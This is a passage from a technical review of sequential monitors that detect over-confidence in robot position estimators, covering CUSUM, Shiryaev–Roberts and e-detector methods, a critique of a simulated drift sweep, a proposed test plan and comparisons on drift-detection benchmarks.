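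Restarts at planned times still leave a long delay when the fault begins in the middle of a mission. CUSUM, a method from the 1950s, removes this delay by raising the evidence to 1 before each bet if it has fallen below 1. The related Shiryaev–Roberts method adds 1 to the evidence before each bet. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) extend both methods to bets of the kind described here and call the resulting quantities e-detectors.

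In the gambling picture, Shiryaev–Roberts gives the gambler a new unit of money before every prediction, and the gambler stakes everything each time. After n predictions at fair odds, the gambler has n units on average. If the alarm sounds at A units, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least A predictions. This bound replaces the limit on the probability of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime, and a false alarm becomes almost certain if the monitor runs long enough.

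A threshold of 20 would now guarantee an average of only 20 predictions between false alarms, so the threshold has to be much higher. For a mission of known length, an engineer needs to bound the probability of a false alarm within m predictions. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows that this probability is at most m/A, where A is the threshold. For missions of 2,000 predictions and a 5% limit, the threshold is 40,000. The added delay is acceptable because delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold.

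Farran starts a new bet at every prediction but keeps the lifetime bound by dividing the initial stake among the bets. The bet that starts at prediction τ gets a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)). The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. Later bets start with less money and need longer to reach the threshold. The table shows each method applied to the same coverage bet, with a drop to 80% coverage after a long calibrated period.

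| Method | Limit on false alarms | Delay after 1,000 calibrated predictions | Delay after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running product, threshold 20 | 5% over the monitor's lifetime | 890 | 830,000 |
| Farran's weighted starts, threshold 20 | 5% over the monitor's lifetime | 380 | 690 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold 40,000 | 5% in the first 2,000 predictions; 40,000 predictions between false alarms on average | 240 or less | 240 or less |

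The middle row reflects a general pattern described by Shin and colleagues, in which a lifetime bound makes the delay grow with the logarithm of the fault's start time. Because this added delay is modest, the single running product is hard to justify for a robot that makes more than a few hundred predictions between restarts. Shiryaev–Roberts is faster still, but over a million predictions it could raise about 25 false alarms, each of which might stop the robot.

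Farran uses the weighted starts in a different test, which checks for any change in the distribution of PIT values. That test does not detect over-confidence that was present from the beginning, and an improvement in calibration can trigger an alarm. It also learns its bets from past data, so it adapts slowly to a change that follows a long stable period.

### Dependence between predictions

All of these bounds assume that each bet is fair given the earlier results, which can fail when predictions are dependent. Suppose hits and misses come in groups of five, each all hits with probability 90% and all misses with probability 10%. The first five predictions then have a 10% chance of all being misses, and five misses raise the evidence to 32. Over unlimited operation, between 27% and 55% of runs have a false alarm, even though coverage is exactly 90%.

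Small errors matter much less. As long as coverage given the past never falls below 89%, the method used above for 86% coverage limits the lifetime false-alarm probability to about 10%. The main danger is therefore misses that come in runs. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) gives a limit that is too pessimistic here. It studies a monitor whose bets are each slightly unfair, because the true distribution at each step may differ from the assumed one by up to ε. If no bet can multiply the evidence by more than M, the false-alarm limit grows from α to α(1 + Mε)^T after T steps. M is 2 for the coverage bet, so if coverage is one percentage point short, this limit passes 100% after about 150 predictions and becomes useless.

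Such runs occur even when a predictor has no fault. A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity by predicting its next value and then correcting the prediction with a noisy measurement. Consider a robot on a straight track that moves at random by about 0.105 m per step (one standard deviation), with a position sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 m. The best filter for these values moves its estimate by a tenth of the difference between each measurement and its prediction. If e is the error in the estimate, w the robot's random movement and v the sensor error, then

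e_t = 0.9(e_{t−1} + w_t) − 0.1v_t

The filter correctly reports the error's standard deviation as 0.316 m. But nine-tenths of each error carries over to the next step, so successive errors have a correlation of 0.9. After one 90% interval misses the true position, the next has about a 64% chance of missing it, instead of 10%. The bet's expected factor is then 1.6, compared with 1 for a fair bet.

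The filter's innovations behave differently. An innovation is the difference between a measurement and the filter's prediction of it, in this case e_{t−1} + w_t + v_t. The next innovation contains e_t plus new noise, so the covariance between the two is

0.9 × Var(e_{t−1} + w_t) − 0.1 × Var(v_t) = 0.9 × 0.111 − 0.1 × 1 = 0

The two terms cancel, and each innovation gives no information about the next. A coverage bet on innovations is therefore fair at every step, but the same bet on position errors is not.

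The difference arises because the filter is calibrated given only its own measurements, while a monitor that checks position errors also has access to the robot's true past positions. If the robot was 0.6 m ahead of its estimate a second ago, the monitor can predict that it is about 0.54 m ahead now.

Valentin concludes that the robot monitor needs no correction for dependence, because the running evidence requires only correct coverage given the past, not independent predictions. That is the right condition, but a calibrated filter doesn't automatically meet it when the monitor compares its estimates with the true position. Valentin also relies on the fresh random direction at each step. In a two-dimensional version of the example above, this lowers the probability that one miss follows another from 64% to about 35%. That is still well above 10%, so the 5% limit is unproven for this monitor.

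One correction is to check less often. In the track example, errors 20 steps apart have a correlation of only 0.12, so a miss at one check raises the chance of a miss at the next from 10% to about 11%. However, 67 checks then take about 1,350 steps. Switching to an e-detector does not remove the false alarms, because it relies on the same condition. Han and Qu (2026) tried an e-detector on dependent real data in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, and the false alarms continued.

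### The choice of monitored quantity

Innovations also have the advantage that the monitor can compute them without knowing the true state. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions* (2023) describes the two standard checks. One divides the squared state error by its predicted variance, which requires a simulation or an external reference. The other does the same for innovations and requires only the measurements. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) averages the second check over a recent window for online monitoring.

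However, good innovations don't guarantee good state estimates. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports both checks for a simulated drone tracker. The innovation statistic averaged 0.55 when a calibrated filter would average 3, so the innovations were smaller than the filter predicted. The state-error statistic averaged 23.29 when it should have been 4, so the filter underestimated its squared errors by a factor of about six. A coverage monitor on the innovations would have raised no alarm, even though the tracker was badly over-confident. The paper attributes the over-confidence to effects that the two-dimensional filter could not represent, and notes that rescaling the assumed sensor noise could not correct both statistics.

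Innovations are also uncorrelated only if the filter's model is right. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) reports that innovations for vaccinations, one of the measured quantities, remained strongly correlated, but describes the effect on the state estimates as negligible. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm about a filter whose estimates are good enough for their purpose. An engineer has to choose between monitoring a quantity that directly supports the safety claim, such as position error, and one that the robot can observe and that comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

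### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Some outcomes can be checked automatically. If a car predicts where a pedestrian will be in three seconds, its sensors can usually check the prediction three seconds later. But if the car makes a new prediction every tenth of a second, 30 predictions are still unchecked at any moment. A pedestrian who suddenly turns back can make many of them wrong at once, so even a calibrated predictor can have a run of misses.

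Arnold and colleagues give a correction for such overlaps. If each outcome arrives h steps after its prediction, the monitor keeps h separate running products, each updated with every h-th prediction. It then averages the highest values the products have reached and compares this average with a threshold e × ln h times the usual one (e ≈ 2.718). For h = 30, the threshold rises from 20 to about 185. Each product receives one prediction every three seconds, and at 80% coverage a typical product takes about 118 predictions, or nearly six minutes, to reach the threshold. The average can cross sooner if some products grow unusually fast. Without the correction, the calculated delay would be under seven seconds, but the limit on false alarms would no longer hold.

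*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that the guarantee also holds under irregular delays if the delay doesn't depend on the outcome, the misses are independent, and the monitor fixes its bet before each batch arrives. A robot that downloads reference positions at a fixed time each evening could meet the first condition. A robot that gets satellite fixes only in the open could not, because its position estimates are likely to be better there than under trees. If its coverage is 92% in the open and 70% under trees, the monitor receives only the open-ground outcomes, which give no grounds for an alarm.

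A robot's true position may never become available. For other fields, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a "blind period" before outcomes are known, which lasts days or weeks in card fraud detection and months or years in clinical prediction. During this period, operators often watch proxies such as the distribution of inputs or of the model's scores. These can reveal a change in the inputs, but not a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes when the inputs look the same. For example, as a robot's tyres wear down, each turn of the wheels carries it less far. If its only inputs are wheel rotations, they look normal while its position estimates drift away from the truth.

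Solozobov tested this limit by adding artificial drift to about 590,000 card transactions. A combined proxy detected every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which only their relation to fraud changed. Theory predicts this because the proxy had nothing to detect in the second kind of case. Another method estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own probabilities, but it works only while those probabilities are calibrated, so it cannot be used to check calibration.

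*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a controller that requests the true answers for a small random sample of recent predictions and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. The controller allows normal operation only while this limit is below a set value, and otherwise hands over to a fallback. A lack of evidence therefore leads to caution, whereas in the usual arrangement the system continues unless the monitor finds evidence against it.

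The number of outcomes needed depends on the margin between true and required coverage. If coverage is truly 90% and the requirement is 88%, confirming the requirement once with 95% confidence takes roughly 600 randomly chosen outcomes, and a limit that holds at all times takes more. A robot might have to stop at a surveyed marker to obtain each outcome. Such sampling is practical for ruling out severe over-confidence, but confirming a tight tolerance takes far more outcomes.

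### Average and situation-specific calibration

Even a monitor that receives every outcome promptly can miss over-confidence that is confined to one situation. Suppose that 10% of the cliff robot's predictions occur near the edge, mixed at random among the others. Coverage is 72% near the edge and 92% elsewhere. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, so any alarm from the general monitor would be a false alarm, which happens in at most 5% of runs. Near the edge, though, the robot's intervals miss its position 28% of the time, almost three times the stated rate of 10%.

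A separate bet on predictions near the edge would detect the fault after about 27 of them. If the engineer doesn't know which situation to suspect, the monitor can run one bet in each of five situations and average the evidence from the five bets. The bet near the edge must then reach 100 on its own, which takes about 42 predictions there, or 420 in all. The average remains valid as long as the monitor assigns each prediction to a situation before the outcome is known.

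Valentin recommends dividing predictions by their stated uncertainty, typically into three to ten bins. A predictor can be over-confident when it reports low uncertainty and over-cautious when it reports high uncertainty, and the two errors can cancel in the average. Valentin calls this the worst failure mode for safety, because the estimates are then unreliable when the reported uncertainty is low. These bins would not help the cliff robot if it reported the same uncertainty near the edge as elsewhere. Dividing predictions by distance from the edge would help, but only if someone thought to do it.

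Checking a finite list of situations cannot show that a predictor is calibrated in all of them. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster who mixes the correct distribution, in equal parts, with a copy shifted up or down by one unit at random. Every individual forecast is wrong, yet the PIT values are uniform and independent, so no monitor that uses only those values can detect the problem. Someone who also knew the direction of each shift could detect it easily. Valentin accepts that full calibration in every situation cannot be tested from a finite sample.

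### Failures too rare to observe

A monitor that checks 90% intervals can miss an excess of errors beyond the cliff robot's margin of three standard deviations. Suppose that errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, scaled so that exactly 90% of outcomes fall inside the stated 90% interval. About 2.3% of errors then exceed three stated standard deviations, nearly nine times the 0.27% implied by the predictor's stated normal distribution. The 90% monitor cannot detect this excess because the 90% intervals still contain the correct share of outcomes. A second bet at the 99.7% level, designed for a fault of this size, would detect it in about 100 predictions.

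This works because an event with a probability of 2.3% is still fairly common. Under the limit from Agrawal and colleagues, if a failure is twice as likely as its stated probability p, the average delay before the alarm is at least about 7.8/p predictions, so rarer failures take longer to detect. For the 99.7% interval, that is about 2,900 predictions. For a stated failure probability of one in a million, it is 7.8 million, or 90 days at one prediction per second. By then the failure has happened about 15 times on average, which is far too late if each one means a fall over the cliff. If the true probability is ten times the stated one, detection is easier but still takes about two failures.

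A clean record also takes a long time to accumulate. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, an operator needs about three million independent predictions without a failure, under conditions like those in which the robot will work. An engineer can therefore use a monitor to check moderately rare errors directly, but for the rarest ones has to extrapolate from smaller errors and justify the assumed shape of the distribution by other means.

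## Simulation sweeps: how the monitor responds as the mismatch grows

Theory predicts how a monitor responds to a known loss of coverage if the outcomes are independent. Engineers usually don't know how much a given fault will reduce coverage or how strongly the errors depend on each other. A sensitivity sweep directly measures how often and how soon the monitor raises an alarm.

### Valentin's drift sweep

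In Valentin's simulation, a robot wanders at random over a flat map and takes noisy measurements of its distance to beacons at known positions. A particle filter with 500 particles estimates the robot's position. The robot also drifts steadily, but the filter's motion model leaves out this drift, so the estimate lags behind the true position. The half-plane monitor checks 90% intervals and raises an alarm when its running evidence exceeds 20.

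Valentin set the drift to 0.5, 1 and 2 times a baseline value. Each setting had 20 runs of 500 steps, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes a simulation's random choices).

| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Alarm rate, with exact 95% interval | Median step of the first alarm, among runs that had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × baseline | 0 of 20 | 0% (0–17%) | none |
| 1 × baseline | 3 of 20 | 15% (3–38%) | about 330 |
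| 2 × baseline | 9 of 20 | 45% (23–68%) | about 143 |

Valentin concludes that the monitor raises alarms earlier and more often as the mismatch grows. This conclusion is the basis for telling a certifier that the monitor's response "scales predictably".

The counts show a rising trend. The Cochran–Armitage test, which checks whether a proportion rises with dose, gives a z value of about 3.6. A trend that strong would appear by chance less than once in a thousand sweeps. The differences between neighbouring settings are less clear. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives p-values of about 0.23 for half drift against baseline and 0.08 for baseline against double drift. With about 40 runs per setting, a true difference between rates of 15% and 45% would have reached significance about four times in five.

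The missed alarms matter more for safety than the trend. At double drift, the largest mismatch in the sweep, 11 of the 20 runs ended without an alarm. If the robot made one estimate per second, it would have operated without a warning for over eight minutes in each of those runs.

### Why the delay figures are hard to interpret

The median of 330 steps is the middle value from three runs. Even the full range of three values would contain the true median only 75% of the time.

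Both medians also leave out the runs that had no alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) counts a miss as an infinite delay. By that rule, the median delay in Valentin's sweep is more than 500 steps at all three settings, because fewer than half the runs at each setting had an alarm.

Leaving out the misses can even hide the effect of severity. Suppose p_alt is 0.8 and the outcomes are independent. At 86% coverage, about half of 500-step runs would have an alarm, and half of those alarms would come within about the first 125 steps. At 88% coverage, only about one run in six would have an alarm, but half of those alarms would come within the first 100 steps. The milder fault has the earlier median because the evidence shrinks faster at 88%, so the few alarms that occur tend to come early.

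A better measure is the number of steps within which the monitor detects a set share of all faults. For example, Liu and colleagues report that their monitor detects 90% of one type of shift within 72 steps, while an older monitor takes 245. An engineer can compare this figure with how long the robot can safely operate with the fault.

### What "predictable" could mean

In its weakest sense, a predictable response means that a larger mismatch leads to more alarms. Some monitors are designed to behave this way. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026), for example, combines estimates of blur, lens occlusion and other faults in driver-assistance cameras into a single health index, using a formula in which a higher severity estimate can never raise the index. But the formula can't guarantee that the severity estimates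 rise with the actual blur, which only an experiment can show.

The coverage bet is similar, because lower coverage is bound to produce more alarms. Valentin's sweep adds evidence that a larger drift lowers the filter's coverage enough to increase the number of alarms noticeably.

A safety engineer usually also needs the smallest mismatch that the monitor detects reliably, for example in 95% of runs, and a curve that gives the delay or detection rate for intermediate mismatches. Valentin's sweep provides neither, because even the largest drift led to an alarm in only 45% of runs.

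Extrapolation from these counts depends heavily on the choice of curve. A logistic curve fitted to the drift puts the 95% detection point at about 3.5 times the baseline drift, while one fitted to the logarithm of the drift puts it at about 6 times. Both curves fit the three counts well, so the data are not enough to choose between them.

### Measuring the mismatch as lost coverage

Valentin does not state p_alt or the filter's coverage at each drift setting, so nine alarms in 20 runs could be due to a weak monitor or a mild fault.

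If p_alt was 0.8 and the outcomes were independent, an alarm rate of 45% over 500 steps would correspond to a coverage of about 86%, and a rate of 15% to about 88%. The largest fault would then have lowered the filter's coverage by about four percentage points. Valentin suggests a tolerance of one to five points, so some engineers would have accepted this fault and would not count the 11 runs without an alarm as failures. If coverage had instead fallen to 75%, a monitor with p_alt = 0.8 should have raised an alarm in almost every run. The 11 runs without an alarm would then suggest that p_alt was badly chosen, which Valentin warns can delay or prevent detection.

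Valentin gives only one coverage figure for the particle filter, and it favours the milder reading. On a single trajectory, the 50% intervals contained the true position 49% of the time, which is within the range expected by chance. However, the monitor checks intervals at a different level, and one trajectory is weak evidence about three drift settings.

The missing figures could be calculated from the existing simulations. Each setting has 10,000 recorded hits and misses, enough to measure coverage to within a percentage point or two even if successive results are fairly strongly correlated.

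With those figures, the sweep could test whether doubling the drift reduces coverage by about four times as much. It should if the filter's lag is proportional to the drift, because the coverage lost to a small bias grows with the square of the bias. Suppose the baseline drift lowers coverage by one percentage point. Half the drift would then lower it by a quarter of a point, and double the drift by four points. At half, baseline and double drift, a monitor with p_alt = 0.8 would average about 1, 2 and 10 alarms in 20 runs. The observed counts were 0, 3 and 9. The match is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the one-point loss and p_alt are both assumed. On the same assumptions, coverage would have to fall to about 83% for the monitor to detect the drift in 95% of 500-step runs. The filter would reach that coverage at around 2.7 times the baseline drift.

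Lost coverage is also a better scale than drift speed because results measured against it apply to other faults. A monitor that uses only hits and misses should respond in the same way to any two faults that cause the same pattern of misses, whether the cause is wheel slip or a misplaced beacon. Drift speed lacks this advantage because the same drift could reduce coverage much more where beacons are sparse than where they are dense.

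*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a study of text classifiers, illustrates what can happen when shift size is measured on a less suitable scale. It used the distance between the average embeddings (numerical representations of the text) before and after each shift. Across 12 combinations of classifier and shift, this distance had almost no correlation with detection delay (−0.09, 95% interval −0.63 to 0.51), though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The result makes sense if, as the paper suggests, detection depends on how a shift changes the classifier's scores and not on how far it moves the embeddings.

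The quality of the reference data also affects the response. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested an image-classification monitor that relies partly on an auxiliary predictor, and found that detection was faster when the predictor was more accurate. When the predictor was inaccurate, the non-adaptive version of the monitor could do worse than a standard monitor that did not use one.

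A robot in the field has only imperfect position fixes to check its filter against. Suppose the errors in these fixes are independent of the filter's errors and half as large. Even if the filter is perfectly calibrated at 90%, only about 86% of the fixes will fall inside its intervals. The errors in the fixes alone would then affect the monitor about as much as the double drift seems to have. A sweep for a real system should therefore simulate these errors too.

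### The missing null run

Valentin calls half drift "benign" and treats the 20 runs there, none of which raised an alarm, as a check on false alarms. But half drift is still a mismatch, so these runs could be correct acceptances or missed faults, depending on the tolerance. Twenty runs are also too few to confirm the 5% limit. Even a monitor with a 14% false-alarm rate would have about a 1-in-20 chance of raising no alarms in 20 runs.

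A null run, with no drift, is especially important for this monitor because even a calibrated filter's misses can cluster and push the false-alarm rate above 5%. Without a null run, we can't tell how many of the three alarms at baseline would have happened even with no drift.

*Conformal C2ST* (2025) shows how useful a zero setting can be. The paper compares several tests for telling two samples apart, and on a gravitational-lensing benchmark it plots how often each test reports a difference as the difference grows. One competing test reported differences too often when there were none, so the paper treats it as invalid on this benchmark, whatever its detection rate at larger differences.

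Kurečka and colleagues checked more thoroughly, running monitors on 90 cases in which the model was exactly right and 58 in which the environment differed from the nominal model but stayed within its permitted range. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every case. The 58 cases test whether the monitor accepts a harmless mismatch, which is the purpose Valentin assigns to half drift. Keeping them separate from the exact matches avoids the ambiguity in Valentin's sweep.

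A monitor's speed also has to be judged alongside its false-alarm rate. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, simulated a CUSUM monitor for forecasts of yes-or-no events, with 10,000 runs per setting. The monitor took between 14 and 43 time steps on average to raise an alarm when the forecasts were miscalibrated, and it raised a false alarm every 205 to 234 steps on average when they were calibrated. Its detection delays are much shorter than Valentin's, but the two sets are not comparable because the false-alarm rates differ so much. More than 85% of calibrated 500-step runs would have a false alarm at this setting, whereas Valentin's monitor is designed to keep that figure to at most 5%. Franck and colleagues chose the loose setting to save computing time and used a much stricter one in their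 case study.

### Errors outside the sweep

Valentin's sweep covers one kind of fault, a steady drift that biases the filter's estimate. A monitor can respond strongly to one kind of error and miss another entirely, so the sweep can't show how the monitor responds to understated sensor noise, occasional wild measurements or a beacon in the wrong place.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) describes monitors that rank each new observation against a fixed reference sample. One version tests whether new observations tend to rank high or low. If the data move upwards, the evidence of a shift grows. But if a normal distribution widens around the same centre, the extra high values cancel the extra low ones, and the average signal is exactly zero however wide the distribution gets. This monitor's response would therefore rise steadily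 in a sweep over shifts of the centre, but there would be almost no response in a sweep over changes in spread.

To fix this, Kuang and Xia add a second version that bets on the distance from the middle rank. If u is an observation's position in the reference distribution, from 0 to 1, this version uses |2u − 1|, the same folding that Valentin applies to the PIT. Its signal is positive when the spread grows and negative when it shrinks. They average the evidence from the two versions, so the result is always at least half that of whichever version does better.

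The coverage monitor has the opposite weakness, since small biases barely affect it. Valentin therefore tested the monitor on a type of error it detects relatively poorly. The monitor may well respond better to understated noise, but the sweep did not measure that.

A monitor may detect a fault or miss it depending on what the system is doing. In Kurečka and colleagues' example, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells, and the model predicts that each move succeeds 65% to 85% of the time. In reality, a wind raises the success rate to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. One type of monitor uses only the probability the model gave each outcome. If the agent moves left and right equally often, its overall success rate is 75%, which matches the model's central prediction, so this monitor has nothing to detect. When the agent moved left 90% of the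 time, this type of monitor raised an alarm after about 1,200 steps. A monitor that also used the agent's position took about 350 steps, and an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities took about 130.

In their main experiment, they altered the models' probabilities in nine ways, for example by swapping the largest and smallest or by adding random noise, and also tested grid worlds with wind. The ideal monitor raised an alarm in over 210,000 runs. Of those runs, their own monitor missed 5.0%, and two older types missed 15.8% and 21.5%. Comparison with an ideal monitor helps to distinguish a weak monitor from a fault too small for any monitor to detect in the time available. Valentin's 11 silent runs could have either cause. However, the experiment applied each alteration at only one strength, so it doesn't show how the monitors' response changes with severity.

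Franck and colleagues also simulated different kinds of error, with one forecast per step. Their monitor took 28 steps on average to respond when the true log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) were half as extreme as forecast, a form of over-confidence. It took 43 steps when the true log-odds were twice as extreme as forecast, and 37 or 38 when the true odds were double or half those forecast. These are best-case figures, because in each test they designed the monitor for the exact fault they simulated. They tried only doubling and halving, so the response to smaller errors is unknown.

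### Faults that begin after a long normal period

In Valentin's runs, the drift is present from the start, so the sweep doesn't show how much a long calibrated period before the drift would delay the monitor's response.

Liu and colleagues measured how detection delay depends on the size of a shift and when it starts. Their monitors track a score computed from each model input, so they detect changes in the data rather than over-confidence itself. In the synthetic tests, the mean score jumped by 1, 1.5 or 2 standard deviations after up to 4,000 normal observations, with 100 runs per setting. For the smallest jump, an existing monitor had a median delay of 24 steps when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 observations. A sweep over shift size alone would have missed this ninefold difference.

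Their own monitor uses weighted starts, much like Farran's. Its delay grew by only 2 to 4 steps each time the normal period became about 2.7 times longer.

A repeat of the test used 15 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise, after up to 8,000 clean images. With 1,000 reference images and the longest clean period, the median delay was 51 images for the new monitor and 245 for the existing one. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for every method except one older monitor, which reached 10% with the largest reference set. The experiment could measure that failure as well as the delays because it included long clean periods.

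### A stronger design

In a better sweep, the experimenter would choose the pass criteria before the runs begin. Otherwise, they could try several values of p_alt or several run lengths and report the one with the clearest trend.

The number of runs needed depends on the detection rate the engineer wants to claim. A monitor that detected only 95% of faults would succeed in all 59 of 59 runs less than 5% of the time, so 59 successes in 59 runs are enough to claim a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Twenty successes in 20 runs would support a claim of only 86% at the same confidence.

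However, a monitor with a true detection rate of 99% would pass a rule that permits no misses only 55% of the time. Allowing up to four misses in 181 runs gives the same confidence, and the same monitor would then pass about 96% of the time. Similarly, up to four false alarms in 181 null runs support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

For the robot among the beacons, the plan could assume a nominal level of 90%, a tolerance of two percentage points, missions of 2,000 predictions, and 181 runs for each setting.

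| Part of the sweep | Setting | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Null runs | No drift, coverage at least 90% | At most 4 runs with an alarm in 2,000 predictions |
| Harmless mismatch | Drift that lowers coverage to 88% | None; record the alarm rate |
| Graded drift | Coverage of 86%, 84%, 80% and 70% | At 80% and 70%, at most 4 runs without an alarm in 1,000 predictions |
| Other errors | Understated sensor noise, a misplaced beacon and occasional wild measurements, each set to give 80% coverage | At most 4 runs without an alarm in 1,000 predictions |
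| Late onset | Coverage falls to 80% after 1,000 calibrated predictions | At most 4 runs without an alarm in the next 1,000 predictions |

The experimenter would first use separate pilot runs to find the fault sizes that produce these coverage levels. The main runs would then give a curve of detection rate against lost coverage, similar to the table that banking regulators use to judge their checks on risk forecasts. The limit of 1,000 predictions is only an example, and in practice it should be based on how long the robot can safely operate with the fault.

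The row for harmless mismatch has no pass criterion because the adjusted bet is exactly fair at 88% coverage. Its false-alarm rate there could be only slightly below 5%, and confirming such a small difference would take thousands of runs.

All the faults set to 80% coverage should have similar detection rates and delays if the misses are independent. If one fault has a much lower detection rate or much longer delays, its misses probably cluster, and the engineer would need a separate curve for it.

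Valentin's monitor as it stands would probably fail the late-onset test. With the tolerance included and p_alt = 0.8, a single running product would need about 1,450 further predictions on average to raise an alarm after 1,000 calibrated ones. A Shiryaev–Roberts monitor with a threshold of 40,000 would need about 410 or fewer and should pass.

The whole plan takes about 1,800 runs, compared with Valentin's 60. Simulating a particle filter this small requires little computation, so an ordinary computer could probably finish the runs in less than an hour.

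## Benchmark streams and recorded real data

A sweep includes only the faults that its designer thought of. Benchmark streams usually come from other researchers, who share them as a common test for many detectors, so a monitor's designer has less control over what goes wrong. Recorded data contain whatever errors occurred in the world, but nobody knows for certain whether or when the predictor became over-confident, so it is harder to tell a false alarm from a correct one.

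### A monitor for changes in calibration

Farran's monitor, called PITMonitor, tests whether the distribution of PIT values has changed. It repeats these steps after each outcome:

1. Calculate the PIT value.
2. Rank it among all the PIT values so far, and rescale the rank to a number between 0 and 1.
3. Find this number's bin in a 100-bin histogram of the earlier rescaled ranks. The payoff is the bin's share of the histogram divided by 1%, so a bin with a 2% share pays 2.
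4. Multiply the evidence from every start time by this payoff, add up the weighted results, and raise an alarm if the total reaches 20.

If the PIT distribution stays the same, every rank is equally likely, whatever shape the distribution has. PITMonitor therefore doesn't detect over-confidence that was there from the start, but it can raise an alarm when calibration improves. Farran suggests checking the histogram of PIT values after an alarm to see whether calibration got better or worse. PITMonitor can support a claim that calibration hasn't changed since a test, but the test has to show that calibration was good.

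Farran compared PITMonitor with seven standard drift detectors on FriedmanDrift, a synthetic benchmark. The predictor was a neural network that output a normal distribution and was well calibrated before the drift. Each of the 10,000 trials had 2,500 samples before the drift and 2,500 after it. The drift was abrupt, gradual over 500 samples, or local, meaning that it affected part of the input space and expanded in abrupt steps. The table gives the detection rate and the mean delay in samples for each type of drift.

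| Detector | False alarms | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Expanding drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |

The other four detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of trials. Farran ran all seven rivals with their default settings, so some might do better after tuning.

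A trial with a false alarm before the drift could not count as a detection, so PITMonitor, which had false alarms in 3.8% of trials, could detect at most 96.2% of drifts. It reached that maximum for all three types of drift. ADWIN, which watches for a change in the average within a window of adjustable length, also detected every drift that was not preceded by a false alarm. It had fewer false alarms and shorter delays than PITMonitor, so it did better on every measure in this benchmark.

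The case for PITMonitor is stronger in longer operation, because ADWIN limits false alarms only within a single window and the risk accumulates as the stream grows. If ADWIN's false-alarm rate stayed at 0.9% per 2,500 samples, the chance of at least one false alarm would pass 5% after about 14,000 samples and reach 30% after 100,000. PITMonitor limits that chance to 5% however long the stream runs, provided that the PIT values are independent and keep the same distribution. For a robot that makes one estimate per second and restarts every hour, the benchmark results favour ADWIN.

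The benchmark also leaves out the fault that PITMonitor is best suited to find, where an update narrows a model's intervals but its errors stay the same. The rival detectors track the size of the errors, which grow in all three of the benchmark's drift types. They would have nothing to detect if only the intervals changed, but the PIT values would move towards 0 and 1. Farran mentions this advantage but doesn't test it.

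PITMonitor is slow to detect expanding drift because only some of the inputs are affected at first, which makes the signal weak. If the monitor doesn't detect a small change soon enough, it may never do so, because it ranks each new PIT value against all the earlier ones. After a drift, these include more and more values from the new distribution, and the ranks gradually become uniform again. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) describes long delays as a general weakness of existing monitors based on such ranks. The calibrated period in Farran's trials was only 2,500 samples (42 minutes for the robot), so the trials provide little evidence about a fault that begins after months of normal operation.

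### How far benchmark rankings carry over

ADWIN did much worse on another benchmark. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested several detectors on four types of stream, with ten streams of each type and 20,000 samples per stream. With default settings, ADWIN raised false alarms in 18% of runs and missed 60% of the drifts in which the boundary between two classes moved. When Oda adjusted it to give no false alarms on separate drift-free streams, it still missed 60% of these drifts. Page–Hinkley, a version of the CUSUM method, raised false alarms in only 13% of Oda's runs, compared with 99.6% of Farran's trials.

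Several differences between the two benchmarks could explain this. Oda's streams are longer, the task is classification, and the model keeps learning as it runs, which can hide a drift from a detector that tracks errors. Oda's percentages are also rough, since there are only ten streams of each type. But the gaps are too large to be due to chance, so a developer can't use either ranking to choose a detector for a robot.

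Oda also measured how late outcomes affect detection. Oda's own detector took 1,300 samples to find a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes when outcomes were immediate, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 samples late. Published detection delays usually assume immediate outcomes, so an engineer should add the waiting time to them.

### New kinds of object in an image stream

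Franck and colleagues tested their CUSUM chart on an image classifier as well as on simulated forecasts. The classifier estimates the probability that a small photograph shows a vehicle rather than an animal. Its raw scores were badly over-confident. According to the correction curve they fitted, images with a score of 99% showed a vehicle only about 66% of the time, so they corrected the scores using 2,500 images before monitoring began.

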